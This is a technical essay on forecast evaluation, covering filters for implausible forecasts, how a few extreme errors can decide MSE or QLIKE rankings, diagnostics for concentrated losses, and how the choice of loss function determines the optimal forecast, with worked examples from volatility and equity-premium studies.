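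*Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions* (2024) includes checks of this kind in a rolling comparison of volatility models. A window is flagged if the parameters jump relative to adjacent windows, or if the forecast of the log variance is more than 1.0 from the median of the other models in its class. A gap of 1.0 in logs means one variance forecast is about 2.7 times the other. Each flagged window is re-estimated, rather than its forecast simply being overwritten. This makes sense for these models because their estimation relies on random simulation, so a second run can correct a failed one. Least squares would return the same coefficients, so the forecaster would have to lengthen the window, add a penalty or simplify the model.

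### The forecast against the historical range

If the values of a series are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next value falls outside the range of the last $W$ values with probability $2/(W+1)$, which is 9.5% for 20 values, 3.3% for 60 and 0.4% for 500. Ordinary outcomes therefore often fall outside the range of a short window, which makes that range a narrow standard for judging forecasts. The forecaster can take the range from a longer period than the window used to estimate the coefficients, and the full history is usually the better reference unless the level of the series has changed.

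Forecasts should fall outside the historical range less often than outcomes do, because they contain no future noise. In a first-order autoregression with a slope between 0 and 1, the forecast always lies between the mean implied by the model and the present value. If that mean is inside the historical range, the forecast must be too, even when the present value is a record. So when a simple autoregression for a series without a trend forecasts a new extreme, the most likely cause is a bad estimate. Such a forecast can be reasonable if the model includes outside predictors, such as an indicator for a scheduled announcement.

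For a trending series, a limit on the level would reject many good forecasts. Retail sales in a growing economy, for example, reach new highs every year. The forecaster can instead compare the predicted change with past changes over the same horizon.

### Replacing the forecast

A warning can prompt the forecaster to look again. In automatic forecasting, a forecast filter instead replaces the forecast using a rule fixed in advance. Stock and Watson, in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, used the latest value of the series whenever the predicted change was larger than any earlier change. Volatility forecasters more often check the level of the forecast and, if it is outside the allowed range, replace it with the window mean or the nearest end of that range. The table applies these rules to the forecast of 48.1 from the window 10.0, 10.1, 12.0, for which the next value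 was 10.3.

| Rule | Reason for replacement | New forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.1 | −37.8 |
| No change | Predicted change of 36.1, largest past change 1.9 | 12.0 | −1.7 |
| Window mean | Outside the range 10.0 to 12.0 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| Cap | Outside the range 10.0 to 12.0 | 12.0 | −1.7 |

Each of the three rules removes more than 95% of the error. The mean did best because the series fell back to about 10. If 12.0 had been the first value at a new level, the other two rules would have been more accurate.

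The rules also catch different forecasts. If the present value is 12.0, a forecast of 13.5 passes the no-change rule, since the change of 1.5 is less than 1.9, but fails the range test. If the present value is 9.7, a forecast of 11.9 passes the range test but fails the no-change rule, since the change of 2.2 is too large. Replacing rejected forecasts with the mean also creates a sudden step. With this window, a forecast of 11.9 is kept, while one of 12.1 becomes 10.7. The step is most troublesome when forecasting volatility at the start of a crisis. If past volatility averaged 1 and never exceeded 4, a forecast of 4.2 would drop to 1 under the mean rule but only to 4 under a cap. The replacement value can even determine a method's average loss, as it did in a volatility study discussed in the next section.

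### Filters in volatility forecasting

Catching implausible forecasts before use goes back at least to Swanson and White (1997), who compared neural networks with linear models of the economy. In volatility forecasting, the usual reference is Bollerslev, Patton and Quaedvlieg (2016), whose rule replaces any forecast outside the range of values in the estimation window with the mean of those values.

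The HARQ model shows why a filter can be necessary even with a long window. It extends the HAR model by lowering the coefficient on the latest day's variance as the measurement error in that variance rises. Suppose the coefficient is $0.6-0.02q$, where $q$ measures the error. On an ordinary day with $q=5$, the coefficient is 0.5. On a turbulent day with $q=100$, it is −1.4, and if that day's variance is 50, this term alone contributes −70 to the forecast. The resulting forecast is negative, which is impossible for a variance.

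Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, replaced negative variance forecasts from any model with the smallest variance in the estimation sample, but applied the filter of Bollerslev and co-authors only to the HARQ model. Later papers filter all their models alike. Halousková and Lyócsa (2025), in *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy*, forecast the variance of 404 US stocks from windows of 1,000 observations and restricted every forecast to the range of values in the window. Bennedsen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *The "Rough" HAR model*, used 500-day windows for ten exchange-traded funds and replaced any forecast outside the window's range with the window mean.

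Most of the models in these two papers forecast the logarithm of variance. Taking logs guarantees a positive variance forecast and reduces the influence of large values on the coefficients, but converting back to variance magnifies overestimates. A log forecast that is 2 too high becomes a variance forecast 7.4 times as large as it should be. The forecaster should therefore apply the filter after converting.

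### Limits from theory

Forecasters can also set limits using what they know about the quantity, which helps when the window is too short to give a reliable range. Sales cannot be negative, and an unemployment rate cannot exceed 100%. Campbell and Thompson (2008) applied weaker restrictions to forecasts of how much more US shares would return than safe assets. If a predictor's estimated coefficient had the opposite sign to the one theory implies, they set it to zero. They also set negative forecasts to zero, arguing that investors would not hold risky shares for an expected loss. With these restrictions, many predictive regressions forecast better than the historical average return, although the gain in explanatory power was small.

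A forecaster can restrict the coefficients before computing a forecast. In the two-pair window, a forecaster who believes that the series is stable can limit the slope to at most 1. The fitted line then passes through the average pair, (10.05, 11.05), with a slope of 1, and the forecast is 13.0 instead of 48.1.

Limits based on theory don't catch every implausible forecast. Campbell and Thompson's rule would catch a predicted monthly return of −5% but not one of +40%. Theory can also be wrong. Forecasters who treated zero as a floor for interest rates would have missed the negative rates in the euro area after 2014.

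### How a few extreme forecasts changed a ranking of 49 methods

Stock and Watson measured how much a filter matters by ranking the same methods with and without one. They forecast 215 monthly US series, such as production, employment, prices and interest rates, at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. Most of the series ran from 1959 to 1996. They used 49 individual methods: 18 autoregressions, 15 neural networks, 12 smooth-transition autoregressions (whose coefficients shift gradually with the recent path of the series), three forms of exponential smoothing, and the no-change forecast. Another 14 procedures combined these methods or selected the one with the smallest past errors, for a total of 63.

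Stock and Watson re-estimated the models at each date on all the data so far, starting with 120 observations. Because they used expanding windows, their experiment shows how extreme forecasts affect a comparison but provides little evidence of how often short windows produce them. They suggest other causes for the extreme forecasts: breaks in the parameters, time trends that did not belong in the model, and nonlinear estimation that stopped at a poor solution. Their no-change filter took the place of a human forecaster, who would have noticed and corrected such forecasts.

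The table gives ranks out of 63 by average squared loss, at 1, 6 and 12 months.

| Procedure | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, all methods | 4, 1, 1 | 56, 61, 62 |
| Simple average, nonlinear methods | 2, 4, 3 | 60, 62, 61 |
| Simple average, linear methods | 7, 7, 6 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Median, all methods | 6, 5, 5 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Median, nonlinear methods | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
| No change | 63, 63, 62 | 33, 32, 30 |

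At the 12-month horizon, the average of all methods ranked first with the filter and second to last without it. Stock and Watson attribute the reversal to relatively few extremely large errors, mostly from nonlinear methods and, to a lesser degree, autoregressions with a time trend. For some series and dates, the nonlinear forecasts missed by an order of magnitude. At the one-month horizon, the best single method with the filter was a neural network, which ranked 9th overall. Without the filter, it fell to 35th and autoregressions took the lead.

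The unfiltered average still ranked 56th, 61st and 61st under absolute instead of squared loss. Giving less weight to methods with large past errors did not help either. That average ranked 57th, 59th and 59th by squared loss, because weights based on past errors do not guard against a method's first extreme forecast.

The no-change forecast ranked last or nearly last when the filter was applied. It was still a useful replacement, because the filter substituted it only when the original forecast was likely to be much worse. Without the filter, its forecasts were unchanged, but it rose to the middle of the ranking because so many other procedures fell below it.

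### Why the median resists extreme forecasts

The median of several methods' forecasts is the middle one in order of size. Suppose five methods forecast 9.9, 10.3, 10.7, 11.2 and 48.1. Their average is 18.0 and their median is 10.7. If the largest forecast were 4,810 instead, the average would be about 970 and the median would still be 10.7. The average includes a fixed share of every method's error, while the median depends only on how many forecasts lie on each side of it. With 49 methods, 24 can be arbitrarily wrong without pushing the median outside the range of the other 25.

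When there are no extreme forecasts, the median is only slightly less accurate than the mean. In Stock and Watson's filtered results, the simple average of all methods had mean squared errors of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.87 at the three horizons, relative to an autoregression with four lags, while the median had 0.96, 0.91 and 0.90. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, is a compromise between the two. Halousková and Lyócsa use one to combine forecasts from regressions with different sets of predictors, after selecting the group with the smallest recent errors.

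Taking the median of several methods' forecasts does not help if most of the methods fail together. Three regressions on the same short window may share a predictor that has just moved outside its usual range, and all three forecasts can then be extreme in the same direction. If they are three of five methods, the median is extreme too. A more useful set would include a rolling mean, a no-change forecast and a model estimated on a longer history. The forecaster can also take the median of one model's forecasts across different window lengths, if most of the windows are long enough to give stable estimates.

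### Objections to filters, and how to use them

The most serious objection to a filter is that it can block a correct forecast of an unprecedented event. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, and a model that used weekly claims for unemployment benefits might have forecast 13%. The no-change rule would have replaced this forecast with March's 4.4%, raising the error from 1.8 to 10.4 percentage points. A cap at the previous post-war high of 10.8% would have limited the error to 4.0 points. In live forecasting, a person can overrule the filter when outside evidence supports the extreme value, and should write down the reason before the outcome is known. A historical evaluation cannot include such judgments fairly, because the person making them already knows what happened.

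The danger is smaller for slow-moving series than this case suggests, because the filter blocks only forecasts beyond the existing record, and each new record widens the range allowed for the next date. But the objection is valid for any model meant to warn of rare events, where flagging a forecast for human review is better than replacing it automatically.

Filters can also hide a defective model. If a filter replaces 5 forecasts in 1,000, the score still mostly reflects the model, but if it replaces 150, the score reflects a mixture of the model and the replacement rule. The number of replacements should therefore appear next to the score. Scoring the replacement value as a separate method on every date also helps. If the replacement value is the window mean, for example, and using it on every date does as well as the filtered model, the model adds nothing.

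A further problem is that there are many possible filters. A filter can take its limits from the window or the full history, test the level or the change, and substitute the latest value, the mean or the nearest limit. These options alone give 12 rules, and the researcher must also decide how far beyond the limits a forecast may go. A researcher who tries them all and keeps the one with the lowest loss has fitted the filter to the outcomes. Fixing the rule before scoring any forecasts, or choosing it on an earlier period, avoids this. The limits at each date must also come from data available then, because the range of the whole sample includes later extremes.

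The same rule should apply to every method, including the benchmark. Christensen and colleagues filtered only the HARQ model, which is understandable given how that model can fail, but this gave it a protection that the other methods lacked. A stable method may never trigger a common rule, but every method would have the same protection.

The filtered score estimates how accurate the forecasts would be if the filter were used in practice. Comparing it with the unfiltered score shows how much the model depends on the filter. If the two scores rank the methods differently, the forecaster should list the dates on which the filter acted, with the original forecast, the replacement and the outcome. Readers can then judge whether the filter removed absurd forecasts or ones that had correctly predicted an unusual change.

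## How a few errors decide the average, and how to detect it

A forecast filter cannot prevent every large error, because some bad forecasts fall inside the range it permits and some outcomes are far from every method's forecast. A few errors may therefore be far larger than the rest, and they can determine which method has the lower average loss.

Suppose method A makes 99 errors of size 1 and one of size 30, while method B makes 100 errors of size 2. A is more accurate on 99 dates out of 100. Its MAE is 1.29, lower than B's 2, but its MSE is 9.99, more than double B's 4. The one large error accounts for 90% of A's total squared loss (900 of 999) and 23% of its total absolute loss (30 of 129).

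### Why one value can move a mean without limit

A mean gives each of $n$ losses the weight $1/n$, however large the loss is, so a single loss can raise the mean without limit. If one of 100 losses rises by 100, the mean rises by 1, and if it rises by a million, the mean rises by 10,000. By contrast, A's median absolute error is 1 whether the large error is 30 or 30 million.

The table shows A's scores as the large error grows and the other 99 stay at 1.

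| Large error | MSE | Share of squared loss | MAE | Share of absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.99 | 50% | 1.09 | 9% |
| 17.3 | 3.98 | 75% | 1.16 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.99 | 90% | 1.29 | 23% |
| 101 | 103 | 99% | 2.00 | 51% |
| 300 | 901 | 99.9% | 3.99 | 75% |

A ranks worse on MSE once its large error exceeds about 17.3, and worse on MAE once that error exceeds 101. MAE is less sensitive to the large error, but not immune to it. Raising the error from 30 to 31 adds 0.61 to A's MSE and only 0.01 to its MAE.

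The ranking also depends on how often the large error occurs. If A makes an error of 30 with probability $p$ and an error of 1 otherwise, its expected squared loss is $1+899p$, which equals B's 4 when the large error occurs once in 300 forecasts. The two methods have equal expected absolute loss when it occurs once in 29. If one large error occurs in 100 independent forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about one in 4,000 to one in 18. This interval includes both one in 300 and one in 29, so 100 forecasts are too few to determine which method is better under either loss.

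The record can also make A look more accurate than it is. If the true rate of large errors is one in 300, about 72% of records of 100 forecasts contain none. A's MSE in those records is 1, although its expected squared loss is 4.

### When more forecasts help

Collecting more forecasts makes an average reliable only if very large errors are rare enough. The tail index $\nu$ measures how quickly errors become rarer as their size grows. Squared errors have a tail index of $\nu/2$. Average loss converges to a finite value only if the tail index of the losses is above 1, and it converges at the usual rate only if that index is above 2.

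| Tail index of the errors | Sample MSE | Sample MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Settles at the usual rate | Settles at the usual rate |
| Above 2, up to 4 | Settles slowly, with jumps | Settles at the usual rate |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Never settles | Settles slowly, with jumps |
| 1 or below | Never settles | Never settles |

Halving the typical gap between the sample average and the true average usually takes four times as many forecasts. For the MSE, it takes about eight times as many if the errors have a tail index of 3, and about 32 times as many if the index is 2.5. If the index is below 2, the MSE tends to grow as the record gets longer. At an index of 1.5, it roughly doubles each time the record becomes eight times as long.

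A longer window raises the tail index of the estimation error but not that of the noise in the outcomes, and the total error has the smaller of the two indices. If the noise has a tail index of 2 or below, a longer window therefore cannot make the MSE converge.

A running MSE that has not settled drifts down while errors are ordinary and jumps when a large one occurs. If A's error of 30 comes on date 50, A's running MSE is 1 up to date 49, jumps to 19 on date 50 and falls back to 9.99 by date 100. Someone who stopped at date 49 would have reported about a tenth of the final figure.

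If forecasts and outcomes are limited to a fixed range, no error can exceed the width of that range, so the errors have no infinite moments and their average will eventually settle. But if the range is wide compared with a typical error, this may take more data than the forecaster will ever have.

### Measuring how concentrated the losses are

The simplest diagnostic is the share of the total loss that comes from the $k$ largest losses. Writing $L_{(1)}\ge L_{(2)}\ge\dots$ for the losses in order of size,

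$$S_k=\frac{L_{(1)}+\dots+L_{(k)}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}L_t}.$$

Computing it for $k=1$, 5 and about 1% of the dates is useful because several moderately large errors can together dominate a score even if no single error does.

The effective number of errors condenses the whole set of losses into one figure:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum L_t\right)^2}{\sum L_t^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all the losses are the same, as they are for B, and 1 when the entire loss comes from a single date. For A, it is $999^2/810{,}099$, or about 1.2, with squared losses and $129^2/999$, or about 16.7, with absolute losses. A's MSE therefore depends on little more than one error, although the record has 100 dates.

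Even well-behaved errors are somewhat concentrated, so the forecaster needs a standard of comparison. The table compares A with 100 independent, normally distributed errors.

| | A, squared | A, absolute | Normal, squared | Normal, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest loss | 90% | 23% | about 7% | about 3% |
| Effective number of errors | 1.2 | 16.7 | about 33 | about 64 |
| Standard error, as a share of the mean | 90% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

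The last row follows from the one above it. For independent losses, the standard error divided by the mean is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}-\frac1n}.$$

A's MSE of 9.99 thus has a standard error of about 9. That figure understates the uncertainty when the errors have a tail index of 4 or below, because their squares then have infinite variance, while the variance computed from any sample is finite.

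**Scores without the worst dates.** The mean without date $i$ is $(n\bar L-L_i)/(n-1)$, where $L_i$ is the loss on date $i$ and $\bar L$ is the mean of all $n$ losses. Leaving out A's worst date lowers its MSE from 9.99 to 1. B's MSE without that date is still 4, so the MSE ranking reverses. Both scores have to leave out the same date so that they cover the same outcomes.

A related check is to count the fewest dates whose removal reverses the ranking. For the MSE, removing one date is enough. For the MAE, A leads B by 71 units in total and each ordinary date contributes 1, so B moves ahead only after 72 of A's good dates are removed. A ranking that takes 72 removals out of 100 dates to reverse is much harder to attribute to an accident.

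These recalculated scores measure sensitivity and cannot replace the full score, because dropping dates on which A did badly favours A. Choosing dates by the size of the outcome distorts the scores in a similar way. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) found that a perfect forecast had the lowest MAE and MSE over all dates. When only the largest 5% of outcomes were scored, a misguided forecast that always predicted extremes did best. Leaving out the largest outcomes would instead favour methods that never predict large values.

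**The largest-loss ratio.** To see whether the average is settling, the forecaster can plot the largest loss so far as a share of the running total:

$$R_t=\frac{\max_{s\le t}L_s}{\sum_{s\le t}L_s}.$$

If losses are independent, this ratio falls towards zero as the number of forecasts grows when their mean is finite, but keeps returning to high values when it is infinite. When the large error in the example comes on date 50, the ratio for squared losses is 2% on date 49, 95% on date 50 and 90% on date 100. If every later error were of size 1, the ratio would fall to 10% after about 8,100 forecasts in total.

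The same plot for the fourth powers of the errors tests whether the squared errors have a finite variance, which the standard error above requires. A low ratio is weaker evidence than a high one, because a method's largest possible error may not have occurred yet.

**Estimating the tail index.** The usual estimator, named after Bruce Hill, uses only the $k+1$ largest absolute errors, $|e|_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge|e|_{(k+1)}$:

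$$\hat\nu=\left[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{|e|_{(i)}}{|e|_{(k+1)}}\right]^{-1}.$$

The estimate can depend heavily on $k$. For A, it is $k/3.4$, because only the largest error contributes to the sum ($\ln(1/1)=0$ for the others). With $k=5$ the estimate is 1.5, so the MSE would never settle. With $k=10$ it is 2.9, which implies slow settling, and with $k=20$ it is 5.9, which implies no problem. Real errors are not tied at one value, but choosing $k$ is still difficult, because a small $k$ leaves too few errors for a precise estimate and a large $k$ brings in ordinary errors that contain no information about the tail.

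For independent errors, the standard error of the tail index estimate is roughly $\hat\nu/\sqrt k$. An estimate of 3 from the ten largest errors has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 4.9, which covers three of the four rows in the table of tail indices. Separating an index of 3 from one of 4 takes about 35 tail errors. If the tail is the largest 5% of errors, this requires 700 forecasts, and more when neighbouring errors come from overlapping windows. In a short record, the loss share and the effective number of errors are more useful because they describe the losses that occurred and do not extrapolate.

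### Plotting the loss difference over time

All these diagnostics ignore the order of the dates. To see when one method gained on another, the forecaster can add up the loss differences:

$$D_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(L_{B,s}-L_{A,s}\right).$$

The line rises when A does better and falls when B does. Its final height divided by $n$ is B's average loss minus A's. In the example with squared loss, each ordinary date adds 3 and the date with the large error subtracts 896. If that date is the 50th, the line climbs to 147, drops to −749 and then climbs to −599. Under absolute loss, it climbs to 49, drops to 21 and ends at 71. Both lines show that A did better on every date except one, which can't be seen from the averages alone.

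The plot became well known through Welch and Goyal (2007), *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. They tested variables that earlier papers had proposed as predictors of the equity premium, which is the return on US shares minus the short-term interest rate. For each variable, they estimated a regression on an expanding window, forecast the next year's premium and plotted the cumulative squared error of the historical average minus that of the regression. A reader can change the starting date by redrawing the zero line at the curve's height on the new date.

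Many of the curves rose sharply during the oil-shock recession of 1973–75. The S&P 500 index fell from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974 and recovered to 95.19 by June 1975. The table shows how this episode affected the results for four predictors, alongside their out-of-sample R-squared, which is positive when the regression's MSE, adjusted for the number of coefficients, is lower than that of the historical average.

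| Predictor | Part played by the oil shock | R-squared, all forecasts | R-squared, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | Over half the gain in its best period, 1937–84 | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Investment-capital ratio | About half the gain | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Share of equity in new issues | Made the result statistically significant | 2.0% | −15.3% |
| Dividend yield | Unimportant | −1.9% | −20.8% |

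The share of equity in new issues was the only predictor constructed without later data whose annual forecasts beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin. Welch and Goyal's plot helps explain why other researchers had disagreed about this variable, as it shows that moving the last year of the sample slightly could change whether the result was significant. Switching to absolute errors did not resolve such problems, since Welch and Goyal had also compared mean absolute errors in earlier drafts and found similar results.

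They warn against reading either too much or too little into the episode. The decisive years were consecutive and unusual, so they do not count as several independent successes. But nobody knows how to identify such years in advance without a model, and a good forecast during a large shock is valuable. Their stronger evidence against the predictors is that none of the models performed well in the following 30 years. A model that helps only in rare crises could be worth having if it did little harm in between, but these models steadily underperformed.

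The forecastdom tutorial *Replicating Welch & Goyal (2008)* reproduces the curve for the dividend-price ratio from annual data for 1872–2005. The curve is nearly flat for the first half-century. It then climbs from the Second World War to the early 1970s, peaks around the oil shock and drops steeply through the 1990s, ending below zero. An evaluation that ended in 1975 would have favoured the ratio, while one that began in 1976 would have rejected it. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) also tested 29 newer variables, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of these were no longer significant even within the estimation sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly outside it.

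These plots can mislead in two ways. Squared losses are larger in volatile periods, so the line moves more then, even if the methods' relative accuracy has not changed. A running sum of pure noise also tends to have long swings that look like trends, so a smooth-looking climb does not prove a lasting advantage.

### One negative forecast among 3,553

*Information Flow and Market Risk* contains an extreme example of a single forecast deciding an average. In this study, Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) tested whether financial news improves volatility forecasts for eleven US stocks. Their largest linear model, HAR-Full, adds an index of expected market volatility, an investor survey and measures of news sentiment to a HAR-type regression, and has 40 predictors and a constant. In the rolling part of the study, they estimated it at only five dates, each time from the latest 252 observations,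 so in the case described here each set of coefficients was used for about 710 trading days.

They scored the forecasts with QLIKE, a loss for volatility forecasts. With $y$ for actual volatility and $f$ for the forecast,

$$\text{QLIKE}=r-\ln r-1,\qquad r=\frac{y^2}{f^2}.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect forecast and penalises forecasts that are too low much more than those that are too high. The loss is 3.6 when the forecast is ten times the actual volatility and 94.4 when it is one tenth.

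On 30 July 2015, HAR-Full's five-day forecast for Mastercard was −0.0111, although volatility cannot be negative. The actual annual volatility was 0.197, or 19.7%. QLIKE is unsuitable for negative forecasts, so Lis and colleagues had set a floor of 0.000001 for every forecast. Replacing −0.0111 with this floor makes $r$ about 39 billion. This one loss raises the mean QLIKE of Mastercard's 3,553 five-day forecasts to about 11 million. It comes from one forecast in nearly 52,000, yet it raises the average across all eleven stocks to about a million.

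Lis and colleagues recomputed the Mastercard score with higher floors.

| Floor | Forecasts replaced | Mean QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | about 11 million |
| 0.00001 | 1 | about 110,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1,096 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.257 |

Until the last row, each tenfold increase in the floor divides the mean by about 100, because the loss is proportional to $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the forecast. The choice of floor therefore determines almost all of the score in those rows. At 0.01, the floor also raises a second forecast, which is positive but very small. The forecast of 30 July still contributes about 42% of the mean.

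HAR-Full's high MSE comes from many poor forecasts for this stock, not just the one on 30 July. The squared error on that date is $(0.19726+0.0111)^2$, or 0.0434, which is about 2% of the model's total squared loss. HAR-Full's MSE is 0.000526, nearly ten times the plain HAR benchmark's 0.000055, and leaving out that date would hardly change the comparison. The enormous QLIKE makes the other poor forecasts easy to overlook.

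A date can therefore dominate one loss and barely affect another, so the forecaster should compute the loss share separately for each measure. Pollok (2022), citing Patton, notes in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* that the ranking of volatility forecasts is often unclear and may change with how they are evaluated. The figure of 11 million should not be quoted as a measure of how bad HAR-Full was, but the QLIKE alone does not show that it was a good model with one unlucky forecast either. Lis and colleagues kept the original floor and the observation in their main results and reported the other floors as a sensitivity check. Their verdict on HAR-Full does not depend on this date, because the model had a lower QLIKE than HAR in only one of the 33 combinations of stock and horizon under rolling estimation.

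### Tracing a dominant date

If one date dominates the score, the forecaster should find the cause of the error before deleting the date, changing the loss or deciding which method forecasts better. The large error may come from faulty data, a bad estimate or a real event. A useful first step is to compare both the forecast and the outcome with the history of the series. An implausible forecast and an ordinary outcome suggest a bad estimate or a faulty input, while a plausible forecast and an extraordinary outcome suggest a real event or a fault in the recorded outcome.

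Common **data faults** include a missing value stored as zero, a change of units and a share price not adjusted for a stock split. Checking a second source usually shows whether the figure is wrong. If the recorded outcome is wrong, the forecaster corrects it and rescores every method. If the fault is in the estimation window, the forecaster can legitimately score the forecast made from corrected data, which measures the forecasting method, or the one made from the data available at the time, which measures the whole process, including its failure to catch the fault.

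**Estimate.** The Mastercard forecast belongs here because it was negative, which is impossible for a volatility, while the actual value of 19.7% was unremarkable. Leverage and the condition number on that date help confirm the cause. Refitting the model with a longer window or a ridge penalty also helps, because if the error shrinks to an ordinary size, the original estimate was responsible. Any remedy must then apply to all dates and methods, since repairing only the date with the large error would use knowledge of the outcome. The original score must be reported next to the new one.

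A model may also beat a benchmark because the benchmark was badly estimated. With expanding windows, Lis and colleagues' model with news variables had a lower QLIKE than HAR in only two of the 33 combinations, Johnson & Johnson and JPMorgan at 22 days. In both, nearly all the gain came from the first of five test periods. For Johnson & Johnson, the news model's mean loss was 0.0446 lower than HAR's in that period, and the two differed by at most 0.001 in each of the other four. The first HAR estimate used only 337 observations, and its coefficients on past volatility summed to 0.61, compared with 0.98 or 0.99 later. A naive forecast beat HAR by even more in the same two cases. The main reason for the news model's gain was therefore probably a poor early HAR estimate, and Lis and colleagues do not treat the gain as evidence that news helps.

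The same check works across series. At 22 days, the naive forecast's average QLIKE over the eleven stocks was 33% below HAR's, but three stocks accounted for more than the whole reduction. HAR did better on six of the eleven.

A real event can decide a ranking even when every method misses it badly. Suppose two methods miss an outcome by 30 and by 29. Their squared losses are 900 and 841, a difference of 59, equal to almost 20 of the ordinary dates on which A gains 3 over B. Under absolute loss, the difference is only 1. The method with the error of 29 may have been closer only because its forecast happened to be slightly higher that day. The forecaster can check whether one method's forecasts had moved towards the outcome before it happened.

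An event can also change the relationship between the predictors and the outcome, and then more large errors follow the first. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 forecasting models artificially corrupted histories and scored their forecasts against the true outcomes. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same when only the recorded values were corrupted, but it was reshuffled when the faults imitated a change in the process that generates the data. Faults of this second kind also caused all the catastrophic failures. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst under these tests, so a low average error over a calm period is a poor guide to how badly a method can fail.

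Large errors often come in runs, because neighbouring windows share most of their observations and events can last for months. Removing only the worst date may leave the rest of the episode in the score. It is better to treat the whole run as one episode, as Welch and Goyal did with the oil shock, and to report the scores with and without it.

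## Choosing an accuracy measure

When a single error accounts for most of the MSE, a forecaster may want to switch to a measure that gives large errors less weight. But the best forecast depends on the measure, so switching can also change which quantity the methods should predict.

### What each measure rewards

Suppose a spare part sells 10 units in 30% of weeks and none in the others, and the busy weeks can't be predicted. Average sales are 3 units a week, and the median is 0.

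| Forecast | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 70 | 7.0 |

The mean minimises expected squared loss, because that loss equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The median minimises expected absolute loss, because raising a forecast slightly increases the error when the outcome is below it and reduces the error by the same amount when the outcome is above it. The expected error is therefore lowest when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast.

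A forecaster who wants the lowest MAE should therefore predict zero sales every week, and a shop that followed this forecast would never stock the part. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for such series. When outcomes are spread symmetrically, the mean and median are the same, so the same forecast minimizes both absolute and squared error. Market volatility and sales of slow-moving products are usually far from symmetric.

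*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value was the square of a normal variable whose variance changed from day to day, and the long-run average of the values was 1. A "statistician" knew each day's variance and forecast that day's true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
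|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician ranks first only on squared error. The statistician had the best information but forecast the wrong quantity for the other three measures. With the same information, forecasting 0.455 times the day's variance lowers the absolute error to 0.86, and forecasting 2.366 times the variance lowers the error in the last column to 0.75. When errors are divided by the outcome, the best strategy is to forecast almost zero every day, which scores 1.00 and requires no information. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests forecasts should name the loss in advance or the quantity they want, such as the mean.

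The loss used in estimation matters for the same reason. Least squares estimates a mean, so a method fitted by least squares is at a disadvantage when outcomes are skewed and methods are ranked by MAE. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that scored every method by MAE but fitted the new method with absolute loss and its competitors with squared loss. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), which deals with infectious diseases, a naive method's one-step-ahead forecasts had lower absolute and percentage errors than a statistical model's. One likely reason is that the model's forecasts were optimal only under squared loss.

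A mismatch does not always change the ranking of methods. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a comparison in which many measures agreed on the best methods when the sample was large.

### Resistant measures

Besides the median absolute error, several measures limit the effect of large errors. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest losses and averages the rest. A capped (or winsorised) mean replaces every loss above a limit with that limit before averaging. Huber loss, used in robust regression, can also be used to score forecasts. The win rate is the share of dates on which one method has a smaller error than another, and the average rank extends this comparison to several methods.

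The geometric mean of relative errors divides one method's absolute error by another's at each date, multiplies the ratios and takes the $n$th root:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_{A,t}|}{|e_{B,t}|}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Error ratios of 0.5 and 2 have a geometric mean of 1. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25 whichever method's error is in the denominator, so the method in the numerator would appear worse either way.

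The table applies these measures to method A, with 99 errors of size 1 and one of size 30, and method B, with 100 errors of size 2.

| Measure | A | B | A if its large error were 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 9.99 | 4 | 90,001 |
| MAE | 1.29 | 2 | 30.99 |
| Median absolute error | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean squared loss without the largest 5% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean squared loss, capped at 25 | 1.24 | 4 | 1.24 |
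| Mean Huber loss, threshold 2 | 1.08 | 2 | 60.5 |
| Geometric mean of errors relative to the other method | 0.52 | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| Win rate | 99% | 1% | 99% |

Only the MSE ranks B first when the large error is 30. When it is 3,000, MAE and Huber loss also rank B first, while the other five measures change little or not at all.

The median absolute error would still be 1 if A had made 49 errors of 30. A trimmed mean excludes all the large errors only if there are no more of them than it drops. With six errors of 30 instead of one, dropping the five largest would leave one in, and A's score would rise from 1 to 10.5. Trimming can also remove different dates for each method, so that the two averages cover different outcomes.

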